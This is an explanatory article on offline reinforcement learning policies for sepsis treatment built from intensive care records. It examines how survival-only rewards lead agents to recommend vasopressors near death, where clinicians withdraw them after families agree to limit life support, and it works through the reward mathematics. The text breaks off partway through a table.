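# Survival-Only Rewards and the Withdrawal of Life Support in Offline Treatment Policies

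## How treatment policies are learned from intensive care records, and how life support is stopped

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions from the rewards and penalties that follow them. Offline reinforcement learning does this from a fixed set of past records, without trying any new action. Intensive care units record blood pressures, laboratory results and drug doses around the clock, and researchers have used those records to derive rules for treating very sick patients, such as how much of a drug to give or when to take someone off a ventilator. These rules, called policies, map a patient's recorded condition to a treatment.

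Researchers train many of these policies with patient survival as the only measure of success. But a large share of deaths in intensive care follow a decision by doctors and family to limit or stop life support, and the data prepared for machine learning often leave out that decision.

### Learning a policy from records

The AI Clinician, a much-discussed example, is a program that proposes doses for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, using 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston teaching hospital. Each patient's record covers up to 72 hours, from one day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after, divided into four-hour steps.

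At each step, the record holds 48 variables: demographics, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, and the fluids and drugs the patient received. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar ones, called *states*. Each record ends in one of two additional states, death or discharge.

An *action* is a pair of doses, one of intravenous fluid and one of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each dose has five levels, which are zero and four ranges that divide the non-zero doses into quarters, so there are 25 possible actions. The top vasopressor range begins at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, expressed as the equivalent dose of norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. The level for each four-hour step is based on the highest dose during that step, so if a nurse turns off a pump halfway through,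 the dose counts as zero only from the next step.

The *reward* comes once, at the end of the record, and is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. Researchers call this a terminal reward, as opposed to the intermediate rewards a designer can give at each step for a better blood pressure or a lower predicted risk. The record covers at most three days, but the outcome can come much later. In the MIMIC-III group, 18.9% of patients had died by day 90 and only 7.4% died in the intensive care unit, so more than half of the penalties come from deaths outside the unit.

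Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, explaining why they rewarded survival and not blood pressure. They noted that trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can worsen survival in the long term. They chose survival at 90 days "as this is what matters to patients". That is surely right for most people who enter intensive care, but less clearly so for someone who has asked not to be kept alive by machines.

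Because the reward arrives late, the program uses *Q-values* to pass credit back to earlier decisions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward expected from taking that action and then following a given policy. A *discount factor*, γ, shrinks later rewards. The AI Clinician uses 0.99 per step, so a reward of 100 counts for about 90 if it arrives 40 hours later. Komorowski and colleagues chose a value this close to 1 to give late deaths nearly the same weight as early ones. Without the discount, a Q-value is a survival probability on a different scale. If a patient has a chance p of being alive at day 90, the expected reward is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. An 80% chance of survival corresponds to a Q-value of 60, and an even chance to zero.

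The *Bellman equation* ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the present state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The sum runs over all possible next states. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ from s after action a, which the researchers estimated by counting how often patients in the training data made that transition. R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, which is zero unless the record ends there. V(s′) is the value of s′ under the policy, the average of the Q-values at s′ weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

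For example, suppose that, of past patients in some state who received a certain dose, 30% reached the end of their record and survived, 10% reached the end and died, and 60% moved to another state with a value of 40. The Q-value of that dose is 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.99 × 40, or about 44. If a different dose in the same state has a Q-value of 30, a policy that maximises expected reward will choose the first.

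Komorowski and colleagues first estimated the value of the clinicians' policy, which describes how often doctors chose each treatment in each state. They replayed 500,000 patient histories, drawn repeatedly from the data, and after every step moved the Q-value of the action taken slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the next action. They then searched for a better policy using policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, computes the values of all states under it, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The final policy recommends one pair of doses for each state, and they estimated that it would do better than the clinicians had.

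All of this had to happen offline, because a program that learned to dose vasopressors by trial and error would kill people. The AI Clinician therefore never tried a dose on anyone. As a further safeguard, its designers restricted it to treatments that clinicians had used fairly often and dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the data. Komorowski and colleagues reported in their reply that in 513 of the 750 states, the recommended action was one that patients had received more than 5% of the time. They also called the system a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

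Offline learning is limited because the data never show what would have happened to the same patient on a different dose, and clinicians had reasons for the doses they gave. The model assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the available data only partly capture a patient's true physiological state. They also excluded patients from whom, in their judgment, doctors had withdrawn treatment. None of the types of variable in the state describes what the treatment was meant to achieve.

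### Sepsis, vasopressors and the limits of treatment

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the kidneys, brain and heart receive too little blood. Antibiotics attack the infection while fluids and vasopressors keep the circulation going. Clinicians usually aim to keep mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, at or above 65 millimetres of mercury. Nurses adjust the vasopressor infusion as the pressure changes, and a patient in deep shock may die soon after the infusion stops.

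Vasopressors are among the life-sustaining treatments. Mentzelopoulos, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and performance of an end-of-life practice score*, describe these as treatments that prolong life without reversing the underlying condition, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mechanical ventilation and dialysis. These treatments can keep a patient alive through a crisis until the body recovers, but they can also keep organs working after there is no prospect of recovery, when doctors and families begin to discuss limiting treatment.

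Limits on treatment differ in what they imply for a drug such as norepinephrine. A *do-not-resuscitate order* means only that staff will not attempt CPR if the heart stops. The patient may still receive every other treatment at full strength, including vasopressors. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* defines *withholding* as a decision not to start or increase a life-sustaining treatment, and *withdrawing* as actively stopping one that is under way. An infusion may therefore continue at its current rate under a withholding decision, with an agreement not to raise it, whereas staff turn it off under a withdrawal decision.

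*Comfort care* is a change in the aim of treatment as a whole. Staff treat pain, breathlessness and distress and do not try to prolong life. It is narrower than palliative care, which also focuses on symptoms but can accompany full treatment. *Code status* is the order in the medical record that sets out which life-sustaining treatments a patient is to have.

Families often ask for no "extraordinary measures". The phrase comes from Catholic moral theology, which distinguishes ordinary means of preserving life from those that offer little hope of benefit or impose too heavy a burden. In hospitals, people use it loosely for CPR, ventilators, dialysis and high doses of vasopressors. There is no fixed list, and whether a measure is extraordinary depends on the patient. A ventilator is routine for two days after surgery but may be extraordinary for someone dying of cancer. A doctor who hears the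 phrase has to turn it into specific orders.

### Who decides

Patients can seldom take part in the decision to limit their treatment. Nagata, Sprung and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of age in end-of-life practices in worldwide ICUs (ETHICUS-2)*, studied 12,200 patients in 36 countries who died in intensive care or had their treatment limited there. About one in six was mentally competent at the time of the decision, and about one in ten had an advance directive, a document setting out a person's wishes beforehand. Doctors discussed the limitation with the family in roughly 80% of cases, and with the patient in between 11% and 18%, depending on age.

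Doctors usually start the conversation. In *Withholding and withdrawal of care in the ICU of Eastern France*, a much smaller study, the intensive care team began the discussion in 65 of 73 cases, most often because it expected poor survival or a poor quality of life. At a family meeting, the doctor explains the diagnosis and the response to treatment so far, and gives an honest account of the likely outcome with and without further treatment. The family can describe what the patient valued, what he or she would have accepted, and whether survival with severe disability would have seemed worthwhile. Both are needed, because a prognosis doesn't show which outcomes a person would want to avoid. Who makes the final decision depends on a country's law and customs.

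The reasons doctors gave reflect this mixture. Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues (2025), in *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income*, analysed 10,547 deaths from the same international project and allowed for more than one reason per patient. Doctors cited a lack of response to maximal therapy in 46% of the deaths, failure of several organs in 40%, poor quality of life in 32%, a request from the family in 17% and a request from the patient in 9%. Some units also keep written criteria for considering a limit. The examples that Mentzelopoulos and colleagues list include three or more failing organs, which would show up in laboratory results and vital signs, and a living will or a family's request, which would not.

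### How common treatment limitations are

The broadest figures come from that project, Ethicus-2, which followed patients in 199 intensive care units during 2015 and 2016. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) reports that doctors limited treatment for 10,401 of 87,951 patients, or 11.8%. Among the deaths that Martin-Loeches and colleagues examined, 77% followed a limitation, split almost evenly between withholding and withdrawing treatment. Most of the others followed failed CPR or brain death. Of the 2,776 patients in this group who had sepsis on admission, 80% died after a limitation. Doctors had withheld vasopressors in 18% of all the deaths examined and withdrawn them in 14%.

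The share is lower in other cohorts. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that about two thirds of hospital deaths in a Singapore cohort followed a limitation of treatment. *Limitation of life-sustaining therapies in critically ill patients with COVID-19* reports 42% of deaths within 90 days. *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients* reports 37% of 519 deaths among patients with bloodstream infections caught in hospital. These figures differ partly because the studies count differently. The COVID-19 study, for instance, counted limitation decisions made in intensive care but included all deaths up to day 90, even those after the patient had left the unit.

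Much of the rest is real variation in practice. Among patients in Ethicus-2 who died or had treatment limited, withdrawal accounted for 53% in Northern Europe and 6% in Latin America, while failed CPR accounted for 65% in Africa and under 9% in North America. MIMIC-III comes from an American hospital, where these figures suggest that few deaths would follow attempted resuscitation. But its records date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment limitations have become more common over time, so the 2015–16 percentages from Ethicus-2 are at best a rough guide to MIMIC-III.

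Patients tend to die soon after a limitation, but some survive. In the COVID-19 cohort, the median survival after a first limitation was three days, and about 16% of patients were alive after 28 days. In Ethicus-2, one in five patients with a limitation survived the hospital stay. Survival also varies with the type of limitation. In Singapore, 82% of patients with a decision to withhold treatment died in hospital, compared with 92% of those from whom doctors withdrew it.

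These decisions also come early enough to fall within the short records from which a program such as the AI Clinician learns. Nagata and colleagues found that the median time from admission to the first limitation of treatment was about 60 hours in patients under 65, 43 hours in those aged 65 to 79, and 19 hours in those aged 80 or over. Many of the patients are receiving the drugs whose doses the program is meant to choose. The review *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that in the first Ethicus study, conducted in Europe around 2000, 59% of patients were receiving vasopressors when doctors first limited their treatment.

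### The same vital signs, a different purpose

A decision to limit treatment changes a patient's measurements only after clinicians act on it. Two patients may have the same low blood pressure, failing kidneys and norepinephrine dose, but one is under full treatment, while the other's family agreed with the doctors an hour ago that the dose would not be raised again. The AI Clinician's variables place both patients in the same state, so its policy recommends the same treatment for both. Yet the right next step may be to give the first patient more vasopressor and to leave the second's dose unchanged or stop the infusion.

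The dispute over the AI Clinician includes a possible example. Jeter and colleagues, whose criticism the 2019 reply answered, plotted the course of a patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed near 50, well below the usual target, for more than ten hours while the clinicians barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues called this "a very unusual decision" at face value. They thought external factors most probably explained it, without naming any, and suggested that perhaps the patient should have been excluded from the training data. An agreement not to escalate treatment would produce such a record, but so might several other things, and the blood pressures and doses alone are not enough to tell which it was.

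## The observed divergence: agents add vasopressors as death approaches and clinicians stop them

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) compared computer policies with clinicians' treatment of the MIMIC-III patients who died in intensive care with sepsis. As death approached, the trained programs, called *agents*, recommended vasopressors more and more often, while the clinicians gave them less. A single patient whose clinicians barely treated a low blood pressure may therefore not be an oddity.

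### A policy that decides every hour

The study follows adults with sepsis from admission to intensive care until they left the unit or died there. According to the preprint of the same title (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021), the cohort had 18,472 patients, 1,828 of whom died, and the data covered about 2.6 million hourly steps. The researchers excluded patients with more than a quarter of their values missing. They also excluded patients who died in the hospital after leaving intensive care, because they had no data on those patients' last days. The study therefore includes only deaths in the unit, whereas the AI Clinician's data also includes deaths elsewhere.

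Each hour the agent chooses one of nine actions, which combine three levels of fluid (none, lower, higher) with three levels of vasopressor. The cutoff between lower and higher is 500 millilitres in the hour for fluid and 0.15 micrograms of norepinephrine equivalent per kilogram per minute for vasopressor. The AI Clinician has 25 actions, so using nine gives more examples of each in the data.

The agent's input is 41 numbers about the patient, none of which describes the goal of treatment. Most are familiar: age, weight, vital signs, laboratory values, and the SOFA score, which adds up points for the failure of six organ systems. The rest are estimates of quantities the unit doesn't routinely measure, such as the volume of blood the heart ejects with each beat and the resistance of the blood vessels. A neural network infers these from blood pressure and heart rate, using a simple physical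 model of the circulation.

For each action, the agent estimates the distribution of possible total rewards, not just the average. In patients who later died, this distribution had two peaks as early as 48 hours before death, one near the reward for survival and one near the penalty for death. Probability shifted towards the second peak as death approached, and that peak was largest for "no treatment". Nanayakkara and colleagues took this to mean that even one hour without treatment can be fatal for such patients. But the records would contain the same association if clinicians had stopped treatment because the patient was already dying.

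### What the agents and the clinicians did

In the hours before death, clinicians gave vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, but this rate fell rapidly in the last ten hours. The agents consistently recommended vasopressors in these near-death states, and did so more often as death approached. The pattern was the same in validation patients, whose data were not used in training, so memorisation does not explain it.

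Nanayakkara and colleagues then checked in four ways whether the result came from their choice of method:

- They trained agents with and without a sampling scheme that showed the program deaths and near-death hours more often than they occur.
- They replaced the learning algorithm with another that also estimates distributions, quantile regression Q-learning.
- They trained an ensemble, meaning many copies of the network on different random samples of patients, and let it recommend a vasopressor only if a set percentage of the copies agreed.
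- They averaged the copies' estimates, giving more weight to those trained on more patients, and chose the action with the best average.

The results were similar each time, so a quirk of one algorithm or one training run is an unlikely cause. But all the variants learned from the same records, with the same 41 numbers and the same reward, so a distortion in any of those would go undetected in all four checks.

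The disagreement is mainly about whether an infusion should be running at all. According to the preprint's supplement, the agents generally preferred the lower vasopressor level to the higher one, and for patients who died they recommended fluids about as often as clinicians gave them. As mean blood pressure fell, the agents recommended vasopressors much more often. Clinicians did not, although they gave the drugs more often to patients with higher SOFA scores. The difference in response to blood pressure is also ambiguous, because stopping a vasopressor lowers blood pressure. Some of the lowest pressures in the data may come from patients whose infusion had just been stopped.

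### The explanation and the reward

Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote that the difference was "not unexpected" and did not imply that physicians were acting suboptimally. They attributed it to the reward, which they said depends only on the patient's final state and does not account for a family's decision, after talking with the physician, to stop extraordinary measures. They added that such decisions are common but were missing from the training data.

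They did not test this explanation. They did not compare patients with and without limits on treatment, or check whether vasopressor use fell after a change of orders. The paper also suggests that patients in the high-risk states its agents identified could benefit from more frequent vasopressors, and that the clinicians' weak response to low pressure might hint at better treatment strategies. These suggestions are hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the families had agreed to stop treatment, more vasopressor would have prolonged these patients' dying against their families' decision, and the gap between agents and clinicians would not be evidence that the patients could have been saved.

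The account of the reward also needs correcting, because the agents received small intermediate rewards and penalties in addition to +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. They lost 0.025 for each hour in which the SOFA score was above zero and unchanged. When the score changed, they lost 0.125 for each point it rose or gained 0.125 for each point it fell.

Near death these amounts hardly matter. Ten hours at an unchanged SOFA score lower the total reward by 0.25. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.30 to the expected reward. The SOFA score also counts vasopressor doses as a sign of failing circulation, so the intermediate rewards should, if anything, slightly discourage their use. The paper's description is therefore a fair approximation for the last hours of life, and the intermediate rewards probably don't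 explain the extra vasopressors.

The same database provides some indirect support for the family-decision explanation. In *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death*, Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues (2019) studied 6,436 MIMIC-III patients who died within 30 days of admission to intensive care. Fewer than 1% died after a failed attempt at resuscitation, and the authors inferred that the vast majority died because curative treatment had ended. That inference goes a little too far, since a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order can die with norepinephrine still running, but the low rate of failed resuscitation makes agreed limits on treatment very likely in most of these deaths. When staff withdraw treatment, they often stop vasopressors. *Causes of death and determinants of outcome in critically ill patients* describes a unit in which withdrawal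 usually meant stopping circulatory support, organ-replacement machines, or both, while mechanical ventilation continued if necessary.

### An agent that followed the clinicians

A few months later, the lead author published a result that complicates the explanation. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) compared two objectives using the same cohort, state and nine actions. One agent received +1 if the patient left intensive care alive, −1 if the patient died, and no reward at earlier steps. The other was trained to maximise the probability of surviving the stay.

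The survival objective starts from the *hazard*, h(s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will die within the next hour. The chance of living through that hour is 1 − h(s, a). To survive the whole stay, a patient has to live through every hour of it, so the chances multiply. Averaged over the courses the illness might take under a given policy, the *survival Q-function* is

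Q_S(s, a) = E[(1 − h(s₀, a₀)) × (1 − h(s₁, a₁)) × … × (1 − h(s_H, a_H))]

where E stands for the average, s₀ and a₀ are the present state and treatment, and H is the last hour of the stay. The factor for the present hour is already fixed by s and a, so it can come out of the average. What remains is the chance of surviving from the next hour onwards, which is the same function one step later:

Q_S(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × E[Q_S(s′, a′)]

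The average here covers the next states of patients who live through the hour. For the best possible policy, the next treatment a′ is whichever has the highest value:

Q*_S(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × E[max over a′ of Q*_S(s′, a′)]

The value is 1 once a patient leaves the unit alive and 0 at death. Suppose that with a vasopressor, a patient has a 1% risk of dying in the next hour and, after surviving it, a 60% chance of leaving the unit alive. The value of giving the drug is 0.99 × 0.60, or 0.594. If the risk without the drug is 3% but the chance of leaving alive after that hour is 62%, the value of not giving it is 0.97 × 0.62, or about 0.601, and the agent would recommend not giving it.

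The survival version of the Bellman equation drops the intermediate reward, gives a reward of 1 for release, and replaces the fixed discount γ with 1 − h(s, a), where the hazard h depends on the patient and the treatment. A programmer can therefore adapt an existing algorithm by changing one line. Nanayakkara proved that repeated updates converge to a single solution if the hazard stays above some positive minimum until release.

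The terminal-reward agent, like the agents of the earlier study, recommended more vasopressors as death approached. The survival agent recommended fewer, and its curve closely resembled the clinicians'. This agent also had no information about families' decisions. Nanayakkara acknowledged that the missing decisions cannot explain the agent's behaviour and left the reasons to future work.

The contrast is surprising because the two objectives are nearly equivalent. Without the discount, the terminal-reward agent's Q-value is again a rescaled survival probability, 2p − 1, where p is the chance of leaving the unit alive. The survival agent's value is p, so the same treatment maximises both. Two agents that had estimated these quantities correctly from the same patients would recommend nearly the same treatments. The opposite curves must therefore come from the discount or from errors in the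 estimates.

The discount does give the terminal-reward agent a small incentive, which the survival agent lacks, to keep a dying patient alive longer. At 0.999 per hour, postponing a certain death by a day shrinks its penalty from 1 to about 0.976, while the survival agent's value is zero either way. This might matter in hopeless cases, but it doesn't explain the 2022 study, where an extra hour of life at an unchanged SOFA score reduced the discounted penalty for death by at most 0.015 and added a penalty of 0.025.

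Errors in the value estimates are easier to find. In the last 24 hours before death, the terminal-reward agent's median value for patients who died was still above 0.75 on a scale from its lowest value to its highest, which would suggest that most of them were about to recover. Nanayakkara pointed to the fact that most patients in the cohort survived. Longer training may also have contributed. In the preprint, Nanayakkara and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made values far too optimistic a few hours before death, but the follow-up averaged networks saved after five, six and seven passes. The excess of vasopressors near death is a more robust finding than the values, since the preprint reports it at every length of training.

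The survival agent's own weakness is the network that estimates the hazard. Deaths make up only 0.07% of the hourly records, so Nanayakkara sampled non-survivors more often than survivors and took the final hour of a non-survivor's record half the time. Non-survivors were a tenth of the cohort, so even without oversampling them, about 5% of the training examples would have been deaths, some 70 times the true share. A network trained this way overstates risk unless someone rescales its output, and the paper describes no rescaling. The network could estimate a true 1% risk of death in the next hour as around 40%. With hazards that high, outcomes beyond the next few hours count for very little, and the recommendation depends mostly on which treatment the network associates with surviving the current hour.

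That association may make vasopressors look harmful, because clinicians give them to the sickest patients. Clinicians in this cohort gave them in about 17% of all hours but in around 40% of the hours before a death. A network trained to recognise the last hour of life could learn to treat the drug as a sign of danger and steer the survival agent away from it where the predicted risk is highest. Nobody has tested for this effect, and clinicians' reduced use of vasopressors in the last ten hours would weaken it.

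The similar curve also does not show that the agent had learned the clinicians' judgment, because two policies can treat the same percentage of hours but in different patients. Over the whole cohort, the survival agent recommended neither fluid nor vasopressor in 60% of hours, while the clinicians gave neither in 28%. The agent recommended the higher vasopressor level in 1.5% of hours, and the clinicians gave it in 8%.

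The original explanation was that clinicians stopped vasopressors because the goal of treatment had changed, while the agents continued them because they were rewarded for survival and had no information about the change. The follow-up does not challenge the claim about clinicians. It does show that the claim about the agents is insufficient, because an agent that lacked the same information and had nearly the same objective did the opposite. An explanation of the agents' behaviour must also include how they estimated the drug's effect.

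### Other ways to get the same curves

Refractory shock, in which blood pressure stays low despite high doses of vasopressor, is more plausibly a reason for the change of goals than an alternative explanation for the fall in the clinicians' curve. Clinicians may see no point in giving more of the drug, but under full treatment the infusion would normally run until the heart stopped, and the curve would stay level or rise. It falls only if someone turns the infusion off, which is itself a decision to limit treatment. *Timing and causes of death in septic shock* describes a French unit where staff made such decisions together, once all of them considered further life support futile and death inevitable within a short time. Refractory shock is more relevant to whether the agents were right. A patient whose pressure no longer responds to high doses is unlikely to be saved by the lower dose that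 the agents usually preferred, even if survival is the only goal.

Gaps in charting could distort both curves. Nanayakkara and colleagues filled in missing vital signs by carrying the last value forward. If nurses measure less often once a patient is on comfort care, the agent may be responding to a blood pressure from hours earlier. In the clinicians' curve, an uncharted infusion would look like no treatment. Records may well be poor in the final hour, when staff are busy at the bedside or have deliberately switched off the monitors. A steady decline in charting over ten hours is harder to explain unless the patient's care had changed.

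Estimation error in rare states is a stronger alternative explanation, at least for why the agents add vasopressors. The variation in estimates across the ensemble's copies gives some measure of this error. Among validation patients, it was three to four times as large for non-survivors as for survivors, grew as death approached, and was largest for the action "no treatment". *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for intensive care, argues that an agent rewarded only for the outcome can fall into "superstitious learning", because robust patients survive poor treatment and very sick ones die despite good treatment. But the agents in the 2022 study received intermediate rewards as well as outcome rewards and still showed the pattern, so a lack of intermediate feedback can't be the whole cause.

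Random error also doesn't explain the voting experiment well. If the estimates near death were merely noisy, copies trained on different patients should often disagree about whether to give the drug. Their agreement suggests that they share an error or have none. An obvious source of a shared error is the hidden goal change. If clinicians withdrew vasopressors from dying patients, every copy would learn that death follows when the drug is absent. The unrecorded decisions would then affect both curves, lowering the clinicians' use of the drug and leading the agents to overestimate its benefit.

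The graph counts backwards from death, so it includes only patients who died and lines them up by a moment that clinicians could not have known in advance. Many deaths in intensive care are unexpected. *Potential for organ donation after controlled circulatory death*, a study of one Portuguese hospital in 2019, reports that 152 of 311 intensive care deaths followed withdrawal of treatment and 150 occurred unexpectedly under active treatment. Ten hours before an unexpected death, a clinician may reasonably have held back a drug that seems necessary in hindsight.

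Counting backwards from death also leaves out patients for whom the same decision turned out well. Clinicians often reduce vasopressors because a patient is recovering, but that patient appears on the graph only if they later relapse and die. Stopping the drug also partly determines when death occurs. If families agree to withdrawal on different days of the illness and most patients die within hours of it, aligning the records by time of death will group those withdrawals into the same few hours and produce a steep drop in vasopressor use.

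Unexpected deaths alone would not explain the drop in clinicians' vasopressor use, because patients who die unexpectedly under full treatment should, if anything, receive more vasopressors as they deteriorate. The most likely reason is still a change in the goals of care, often prompted by refractory shock. Counting time backward from death makes the drop steeper. The agents' curve is less certain because it depends on estimates of what would have happened to patients under treatment they did not receive.

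### Data that would separate the explanations

Some of the missing information was available in the MIMIC-III database. reprodicu's *CODE STATUS*, a guide to finding code-status entries in several intensive care databases, lists time-stamped values in the MIMIC-III charts that include "Full code" and "Comfort measures only". Ramazzotti and colleagues extracted do-not-resuscitate status from the database in 2019. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, write that historical intensive care data have no goal-of-care labels. This is true of the usual training sets but overstated for the database itself.

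With these entries, a researcher could redraw the 2022 graph separately for patients who died under full treatment and patients who died after a comfort care order. If hidden goal changes explain the drop in the clinicians' curve, the drop should occur mostly in the comfort care group and begin around the time of the order. An equally steep drop among patients under full treatment would be evidence against the family-decision explanation.

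The timing would need care, because a doctor may enter an order some time after the conversation that led to it. Clinical notes can help with this. For *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, two researchers read MIMIC-IV records of patients with a type of brain haemorrhage to establish how each change of code status came about.

Other hospital records could serve as a check. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* studied admissions in 2019 and 2020 at the hospital that supplies MIMIC. It used the times of code status orders, including comfort care, and recorded whether patients were on vasopressors when they died. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* used Stanford records from 2009 to 2013 that contain both vasopressor infusions and signed code status orders.

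To test for refractory shock, a researcher would need doses and blood pressures recorded every few minutes to see whether blood pressure still rose when staff raised the dose. Comparing the infusion pump logs with the nurses' charts would show how many of the apparent stops were gaps in the record.

Retraining the agents could help explain why they recommend more vasopressors as death approaches. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) is a convenient starting point because it uses 20,587 MIMIC-III admissions in hourly steps, rewards only survival, and excludes admissions in which treatment was withdrawn. If an agent trained on such a cohort recommended fewer vasopressors for the same dying patients than one trained on all patients, withdrawal in the data would explain part of the excess. Retraining the survival agent with a properly scaled hazard would show whether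 its resemblance to the clinicians depends on exaggerated risks.

The effect of counting hours backwards from death is the easiest to remove. Researchers could include the patients who survived, group hours by the risk of death as it appeared at the time, and compare what the agents and the clinicians did within each group.

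## What a survival reward asks for when the patient's goal has changed

Better records alone would not end the disagreement between agents and clinicians. Even if an agent could predict exactly how each treatment changes each patient's chance of survival, rewarding it only for survival would still lead it to recommend vasopressors for some patients whose families have agreed to stop them, because the reward does not depend on what the family agreed to.

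This matters for many treatment policies besides the AI Clinician. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a terminal reward for survival as a widely used baseline.

### Any chance of survival outweighs any burden

With a reward of +1 for survival, −1 for death and no discount, a treatment that gives the patient a chance p of surviving is worth 2p − 1. If the patient is certain to die without it, stopping is worth −1, so continuing is better by 2p for any p above zero. With a 1% chance of survival, continuing is worth −0.98 and stopping is worth −1, so the program will recommend the treatment. It will do so whether that means one more day of an infusion or two months on a ventilator, because the formula contains only the chance of survival.

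A survival reward includes no penalty for the burden of treatment, which every patient bears whether or not the treatment works. If we subtract a penalty c for that burden, continuing is worth 2p − 1 − c, and it beats stopping only if p is greater than c/2.

In *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) asked 26 former intensive care patients what chance of survival would make them willing to go through it again. The median answer was 30%, which corresponds to a c of 0.6. Answers ranged from 1% to 90%, and one participant would refuse whatever the chance. The sample was small and included only survivors, recruited from follow-up clinics and support groups. The answers may also reflect the disability people expected afterwards, so 0.6 does not measure burden alone.

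If the patient's probability of survival, p, is zero under every treatment, the survival reward gives no reason to continue or to stop. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) call such a state a *dead-end* in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. Using an undiscounted reward of −1 for death and zero otherwise, they proved that every treatment in a state has a value of exactly −1 if and only if the state is a dead-end. Treatments in a dead-end also tie at −1 when the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, because the expected reward is 2p − 1 and p is zero.

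A program that picks the highest estimate will still recommend something. If it estimates −0.97 for a vasopressor and −0.98 for no treatment, an error of 0.01 can determine which it recommends. When estimates are this close, the mix of available actions matters. In the 2022 study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, six of the nine actions include a vasopressor, so if errors were independent and equal in size, the agent would recommend one in two thirds of dead-end states. Real errors are less regular, and the copies of the network in that study tended to agree. But the calculation shows that frequent vasopressor recommendations near death need not mean that the drug would help.

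Fatemi and colleagues accept that estimation error is inevitable with limited data, and use their estimates to flag treatments to avoid rather than to find the best one. Under their rule, the probability that a policy chooses a treatment cannot exceed the greatest chance of survival that would remain after it. In a dead-end this limit is zero for every option, including no treatment, so the rule cannot settle the choice either.

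### A discount rewards a slower death

The AI Clinician's penalty for death is −100, and its discount factor is 0.99 per four-hour step. Discounted once per step, a death one step away counts as −99, and a death 18 steps (72 hours) away counts as −100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about −83.5. A policy that keeps a dying patient alive for those three days therefore scores 15.5 points higher, although the patient dies either way. (If the first step carries no discount, as in the AI Clinician's Bellman equation, the values become −100 and −84.3, and the gain is nearly the same.) A family that has agreed to comfort care may have wanted to avoid those three days.

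A gain of this size determines the policy's choice when no treatment can save the patient, and it can even outweigh a small chance of survival. Suppose one treatment gives a 5% chance of survival, with the outcome settled within a single step, and another leads to certain death after 72 hours. The first is worth 0.99 × (5 − 95), or −89.1, and the second −83.5, so the policy would choose the second. It would prefer the first only if the chance of survival were above about 8%.

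The incentive to delay also extends to patients who may well recover. If a treatment postpones the outcome by k steps without changing the chance of survival, p, it multiplies the value 200p − 100 by 0.99ᵏ. When p is below one half, the value is negative, so delay raises it towards zero. When p is above one half, delay lowers the value, and the policy favours a quicker recovery.

The incentive to delay death may also extend beyond 72 hours, the longest record in the AI Clinician's data. Its model of how patients move between states doesn't track elapsed time, so a policy could keep a modelled patient alive for longer than any record lasts. A death after 69 steps, or eleven and a half days, counts only half as much as an immediate one. The effect on real recommendations depends on whether the data contain treatments that appear to delay death. This incentive does not explain the behaviour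 of the agents in the 2022 study, because their hourly penalty for organ failure outweighed the gain from delay.

A reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death removes the gain from delaying death, because discounting zero still gives zero. Nanayakkara's survival agent used this reward, but its objective also leaves out treatment burden and the patient's goals. With exact estimates, the agent would recommend a vasopressor wherever it added any chance of survival, so the similarity between its recommendations and clinicians' decisions is not evidence that its recommendations accounted for families' wishes.

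### One reward cannot rank treatments for two goals

A designer can include the goal of care by writing the reward as R(s, a, g), where s is the patient's state, a is the action and g is the goal. Under full treatment, R could be 0 until the outcome is known, then +1 for survival or −1 for death. Under comfort care, R could be a penalty for the distress that follows each action, with no term for survival or death.

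Now consider two patients in the same state, one under each goal. Continuing norepinephrine and the rest of life support gives a 3% chance of survival, and stopping gives none. Suppose that continuing causes distress worth −0.5 in total and that stopping, with good relief of symptoms, causes distress worth −0.1. The values are:

| Goal | Continue life support | Stop and relieve symptoms | Better choice |
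|---|---|---|---|
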